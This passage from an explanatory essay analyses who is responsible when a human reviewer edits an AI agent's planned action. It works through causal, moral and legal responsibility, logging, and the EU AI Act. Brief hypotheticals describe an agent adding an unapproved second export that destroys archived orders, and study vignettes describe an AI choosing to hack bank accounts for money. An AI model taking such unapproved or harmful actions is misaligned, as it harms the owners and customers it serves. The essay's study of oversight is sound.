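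None of these studies separates edits that are bad ideas from edits that are good ideas but break another part of the plan. A better experiment would give reviewers a mix of correct and flawed plans, then run three versions of each: the original, the edited plan without repairs, and the edited plan after a repair that keeps the edit. If the unrepaired version did badly but the repaired one did well, the reviewer's judgment would be sound and the problem would be how the system applied the edit. The cutoff edit could easily be such a case.

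## Who is responsible for an edited action

Suppose the shop's software applies the cutoff edit as a plain substitution, and the shop loses its 5,000 orders from 2024. A month later, someone in finance notices that one is missing. The reviewer changed a date, the agent wrote the deletion, someone may have approved it, and a developer never wrote the precondition that would have stopped it. The shop's owner could reasonably ask any of these people to explain.

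"Responsible" can mean at least three things. *Causal* responsibility concerns whose acts made a difference to the outcome. *Moral* responsibility concerns who owes an explanation and who deserves blame. *Legal* responsibility concerns who had a duty and who has to pay. These can fall on different parties. A reviewer can cause a loss they could not have foreseen, and a company can owe its customers compensation even if none of its staff behaved badly.

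An edit complicates all three because parts of the resulting plan have different origins. The reviewer changed the export's date and left the deletion alone. In other cases, the agent also changes steps to fit the edit.

### What caused the loss

A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test breaks down when there are more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made the difference, yet the votes plainly caused the win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how far each event was from being decisive:

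degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + *k*)

An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree of responsibility is 1. An event that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

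For the shop, let *E* be 1 if the export leaves out the 2024 orders, *D* be 1 if the deletion includes them, and *L* be 1 if they are lost. The loss needs both:

*L* = min(*E*, *D*)

The orders would be in the archive if the reviewer hadn't made the edit, and they would still be in the database if the deletion had used the 2024 cutoff. Either change alone would have prevented the loss, so *k* is 0 for both the edit and the unchanged deletion, and each scores 1.

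These scores don't divide responsibility for the 5,000 orders between the reviewer and whoever answers for the deletion. If a manager approved step 3, that approval also scores 1. Adding a second manager whose approval is also required doesn't lower anyone's score, because either manager could have stopped the deletion. The score falls only when there are more approvals than needed. If one approval was enough and both managers gave it, each scores 1/2.

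Repairs can add causes too. Suppose the agent responds to the edit with a second export, meant to append the 2024 orders to the archive, but the tool overwrites the file instead. The shop then loses the 7,000 older orders. The agent's repair scores 1 for this loss, and so does the edit, since the agent would not have run the second export without it.

The scores also depend on which events the model includes. Halpern points out in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that a model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking caused a person's cancer. Similarly, investigators who list only the edit and the deletion can't find fault with the developer who left out the precondition. Halpern considers this an advantage, because it turns a vague dispute about causes into a dispute about which model fits the facts.

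Some evidence suggests that people reason in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people judged the members of a group playing a counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgments better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far off each player's count was.

### What the reviewer could foresee

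The degree of responsibility takes the facts as known, but the reviewer had to act before the facts were clear. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations that the person considered possible beforehand:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation

Their example is a firing squad of ten in which one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The shooter with the loaded rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. If each shooter thinks any rifle is equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 0.1.

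The shop's reviewer was not certain whether any later step needed the 2024 orders to be in the export. If the screen showed only step 1 and the reviewer put the chance at 10%, their degree of blame is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If the software warned them that step 3 would delete orders missing from the export, and this raised their estimate to 90%, their degree of blame is 0.9. The edit and the loss are the same in both cases.

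A reviewer can also be at fault for not knowing something. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed. But if the side effects were well documented, a lawyer could argue for judging the doctor by what they should have believed. The owner might make the same argument about the shop's reviewer if the reviewer could have opened the full plan with one click. An estimate made after the loss is a worse guide to blame, because by then everyone knows step 3 mattered.

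Adding a warning does not necessarily shift blame from developers to reviewers. Suppose one edit in ten affects a later step, and the software shows the same warning after every edit. The warning carries no information, so a sensible reviewer will still estimate a 10% chance that a given edit affects a later step. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) raises this problem using the case of UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. Its chief executive resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always lose their jobs for ignoring a warning, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

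### Measuring the human share

Chockler and Halpern's measure doesn't produce shares, but another approach does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that 1/(1 + *k*) is a poor fit for people working with machines. It judges one known set of actions, while designers need an average over future cases, and the work of people and machines is usually interdependent. Their alternative uses entropy, *H*, which measures uncertainty in bits:

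Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the action that runs, and *Y* is everything the automation observed, concluded and selected. The ratio is the share of the variation in *Z* that *Y* does not explain.

Suppose an agent proposes a 2024 cutoff in half its runs and a 2025 cutoff in the rest. A reviewer who switches the date in one run out of ten has a share of 0.47, and one who switches it in one run out of a hundred has a share of 0.08. But a reviewer who switched the date every time would score 0, because the final date would be perfectly predictable from the agent's proposal. The share measures how unpredictable the reviewer is once the proposal is known, which isn't always the same as how much control they have.

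Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share of responsibility was often low, even when people had major functions. They conclude that policies of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading.

An average over many runs can't settle who answers for one loss. For single events, Douer and Meyer's 2023 paper offers two other measures. The first is the person's share of the information behind the decision. Let *x* be the probabilities that the person acted on, *x*ₛ those that the system's information alone would support, and *x*ₕ those that the person's own information would support. With *D* as a distance between probability distributions, the share is

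*D*(*x*, *x*ₛ) / [*D*(*x*, *x*ₛ) + *D*(*x*, *x*ₕ)]

The other measure is how reasonable the action was given what the person knew. It compares the expected utility, *U*, of the chosen action with that of the best one available:

reasonableness = exp(*U*(chosen)) / exp(*U*(best))

To apply this to the shop, assume that making the edit straight away is worth 2 if no later step depends on it and −20 if the shop loses the orders. Reading the rest of the plan first is worth 1 either way. Also assume that the reviewer's 10% estimate came from their own knowledge and the 90% estimate came entirely from the warning.

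| Measure | No warning (10%) | Warning (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of blame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reviewer's share of the information | 1 | 0 |
| Reasonableness of editing without reading on | 0.30 | Almost 0 |

The warning reduces the reviewer's share of the information, which measures where a belief came from, but raises their degree of blame, which concerns acting on that belief. Reasonableness is the most informative of the four measures here because it accounts for the size of the loss and the alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out. Even a 10% risk is not worth taking when the loss is permanent and reading three more steps takes a minute. The exact number means little, though, since doubling all the utilities would lower it from 0.30 to 0.09.

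### How responsible reviewers feel

People's sense of responsibility for an outcome seems to depend on whether they had a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six possible actions, but an AI system could grey some out, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. In the final emergency, every action led to a crash.

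Participants who could select only one action felt less morally responsible and less knowledgeable than the others, and thought they had done less to cause the crash. Responses did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions. Participants with one action made the best decisions because the AI had removed the bad actions, so limiting people to one action improved safety the most but also weakened their sense of responsibility.

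Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them couldn't save the drone. If the job has to be finished today, a reviewer who can only approve or reject the shop's deletion is in a similar position. Letting them edit the deletion would give them a real alternative, but Faas and colleagues warn designers against *pseudo-choices*, such as an edit button that changed only the file's name would be. The participants were not experienced overseers, and nothing real was at stake. The experiment also measured how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were.

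### Answerable without being to blame

Reviewers may get more blame than their control over the system justifies. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) summarises the idea as the nearest human operator absorbing responsibility for a failure despite having limited control. A reviewer who saw one call, changed one date and now appears in the log as the last person to touch the export could easily be blamed in this way.

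Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, focus instead on the *principal*, the person who deploys an agent and sets the terms on which it acts. They argue that principals remain answerable for harm even when their instructions were sound. In their example, a research leader's agent handles her email and exposes a confidential manuscript in a way nobody could have predicted.

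The argument starts from the role of the person overseeing the agent, which obliges her to guard against certain kinds of harm, such as breaches of confidentiality. When the agent does the work, she meets this obligation by setting its instructions, checking what it did and revising the instructions. Doing this well doesn't end the obligation. If such harm still occurs, the people affected are entitled to ask her to account for it.

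A principal who is answerable in this sense is open to blame only if she can neither *justify* nor *excuse* what happened. She justifies it by showing that nothing was wrong with the agent's conduct, and excuses it by admitting a fault that she couldn't reasonably have avoided.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid, and nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that the principal has an earlier opportunity, when deciding what precautions to take against that type of harm. This reply better supports the claim that the principal owes an explanation than the claim that the principal deserves punishment. A shop owner who chose to let an agent delete records can fairly be expected to explain the arrangement to a customer whose order has vanished, no matter how careful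 the owner was.

The company that supplies the agent can also be fully answerable, for example if the software didn't follow sound instructions. Baum and colleagues say responsibility is "not a pie", so one person's portion doesn't shrink when someone else is also answerable. Chockler and Halpern's scores can also add up to more than 1, but each score shrinks when there are more causes than the outcome needed. The philosophical account leaves aside agents with several principals, so it doesn't settle how an owner who sets the task and a reviewer who redirects it should answer for the result together.

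### Does an edit make the reviewer the author?

One could argue that a reviewer who edits an action decides what will happen, whereas one who approves it only lets another party's choice through. On this view, the reviewer who edits becomes the author of *a*′ and should answer for it as if they had written the whole call.

Ordinary people's judgments offer some support. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave people stories in which an AI system hacked bank accounts to make money. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved.

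| Who chose the method | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |

Participants assigned more responsibility to whoever chose the means, and an editor chooses part of the means. But the stories contained no edits, and the human in the first row specified the entire method, whereas the cutoff edit specified one date. Participants also assigned less responsibility to the user when the researchers added the AI's developer to the story, so the results depend on who else the story includes.

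The authorship view is right about the new date but goes too far with the rest, because the agent chose the export tool and the file name and wrote the deletion. If editing one value made a reviewer the author of everything that followed, while approving left them almost free of responsibility, cautious reviewers would approve calls they could have improved, or reject them with a comment and let the agent write the same change.

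A better approach traces each part of the plan to the person who chose it or knowingly accepted it. Most philosophical accounts restrict moral agency to people, so the agent can't owe anyone an explanation, and a person has to answer for its choices.

| Part of the plan | Who should explain it first | When others should answer too |
|---|---|---|
| The export's new date, which the reviewer changed | The reviewer | The owner or developer, if the screen hid what the date would affect |
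| The deletion, which the reviewer left alone | The owner who gave the agent the job, and anyone who approved step 3 | The reviewer, if they saw the deletion or a useful warning about it |
| A second export, which the agent added to fit the edit | The owner, or the supplier if the software malfunctioned | The reviewer, if they saw the repair and approved it |

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

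European law assigns duties for human oversight but has no special rule for edits. The EU AI Act imposes most of these duties only on *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Baum and colleagues, oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits. The overseer must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, which is the closest the Act comes to describing an edit.

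Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If a deployer asked an untrained employee to approve a high-risk agent's calls, the deployer would therefore be in breach, not the employee.

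None of these duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the articles on oversight, logging and deployers. Even then, an agent that archives a shop's orders probably won't count as high-risk. Farrag and Saber found nothing in the Act that classifies coding agents as high-risk.

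Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to an AI *system* after its release that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A company that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. A reviewer who changes the date of one export changes an action but not the system, so the edit isn't a substantial modification. Retraining the model on thousands of such edits could conceivably count as one.

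### When an edited action forms a contract

Agents also place orders and accept offers, so companies need to know whether these actions bind them. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's commission on international trade law, published a guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in 2024. A model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it.

Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The guide lists considerations for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person doesn't need to have known about the individual action, and an unexpected outcome isn't by itself a reason to deny attribution.

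Suppose the shop's AI agent drafts an order for 100 boxes and an employee changes it to 1,000. The order would normally be the shop's, because the employee was acting on its behalf and the model law leaves the ordinary law of agency in place. Attributing the order to the shop doesn't settle who is liable, and the shop might still have a claim against the agent's supplier or a complaint against its employee.

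Even so, it can matter who chose the number. Under Article 8, which is optional for countries, the seller can't rely on an automated action if the shop couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. This could help the shop if the agent had produced the extra zero. It doesn't cover a person's typing mistake, which falls under a separate rule in an earlier UN convention. A log that recorded only the final order would not show which rule applies.

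Under an older rule in most legal systems, a reply that accepts an offer but changes an important term is a rejection and a *counteroffer*. The UN convention on international sales treats price and quantity as important terms, but smaller changes become part of the contract under the convention unless the other side promptly objects. If a supplier offers boxes at €10, the agent drafts an acceptance, and the reviewer changes the price to €9, the message no longer creates a contract. The precondition for a later step that records the boxes as bought is then no longer met.

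The rule applies to the shop's dealings with the supplier. It doesn't make the reviewer's edit a counteroffer to the agent, because the agent isn't a party to any contract and has no legal right to refuse.

### What companies' terms and records cover

Much of the legal responsibility for agents depends on contracts with the companies that supply them. In a study from August 2026, revised in September, Farrag and Saber compared those contracts with the published documentation for four coding agents and for the platforms that host their work. They collected 121 items, including 18 policy documents from seven companies. The study covers what companies publish, not how people behave.

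They found a mismatch between the terms of the code editor Cursor and one of its products. The terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion, but the product can evaluate low-risk code changes itself, using criteria the user has set, and record the result as an approval. The user may well still be responsible after delegating the evaluation. However, an approval looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgment, so nobody can use it to check whether the user did what the terms require.

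None of the documents described a record showing that someone had done the check the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that a person submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they examined.

The tools also differ in whose name they put on the work. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its code, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to code reviews under the person's own account, with a label in the text. Neither convention would show that the agent chose the file name and the reviewer chose the date.

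No well-known court ruling seems to have divided liability between an agent's principal and the person who edited its action, though a lower court or a private settlement could have done so without wide notice. One of the best-known decisions about an automated assistant involved no reviewer. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a refund and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

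If the reviewer is an employee, the question may seldom reach a court, because employers are generally liable to outsiders for their employees' mistakes at work. It is more likely to arise when the reviewer works for another company, such as a contractor that checks agents' actions for several shops. Many courts could then use *comparative responsibility*, which Douer and Meyer describe as dividing damages in proportion to each party's contribution. A court would need evidence of who chose what. It would also need shares that add up to the whole, which Chockler and Halpern's scores don't provide.

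### What the log must hold

A log that contains only the executed action would show an export with a 2024 cutoff and a deletion with a 2025 cutoff. It would look as though the agent had made a careless mistake. To answer the questions about cause, blame and liability, the record of an edited action needs at least the following:

| What to record | In the shop's case | What it helps to establish |
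|---|---|---|
| The proposed action, *a* | An export of all orders from before 2025 | What the agent chose |
| The reviewer's version, *a*′, with their identity and the time | The same export with a 2024 cutoff | What the reviewer chose, and what they left alone |
| What the reviewer saw | Step 1 only, with no warning | What they could have foreseen |
| Every automatic change, before or after the edit | None in this run; in another, a second export that the agent added | What neither the agent's first proposal nor the reviewer contained |
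| Every check, with its result and the version it tested | The schema check passed; nothing compared step 3 with the archive | Which safeguards failed or were missing |

What the reviewer saw is the easiest item to overlook and probably the most important for judging them fairly. A single warning made the difference between a degree of blame of 0.1 and one of 0.9. The software should save what the screen showed at the time, because a later version of the interface might display the whole plan and make the reviewer look negligent.

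Each automatic change needs its own log entry. If a developer's code redirects the file after the reviewer has edited the path, a log that compares only the first and last versions will show both changes as the reviewer's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a similar chain of records, from the source data through the decision and the action to its effects, with required fields at every stage.

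The shop also has to keep the log long enough for problems to be discovered. Six months satisfies the AI Act's general minimum for deployers, but the shop might not look for its 2024 orders until a tax inspection two years later. Keeping everything for years is risky because the calls may contain customers' details or passwords. The shop could remove those values and keep a fingerprint of the original call, which would still show whether anyone had altered the record.

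Even a complete log can't show what the reviewer understood. Farrag and Saber note that a person who clicks through one of GitHub's approval steps without reading passes it just as a person who reads does. If the software asks reviewers for a reason when an edit affects something irreversible, the log should keep the answer. It could help the owner see whether the reviewer was careless or had relied on an incorrect record.
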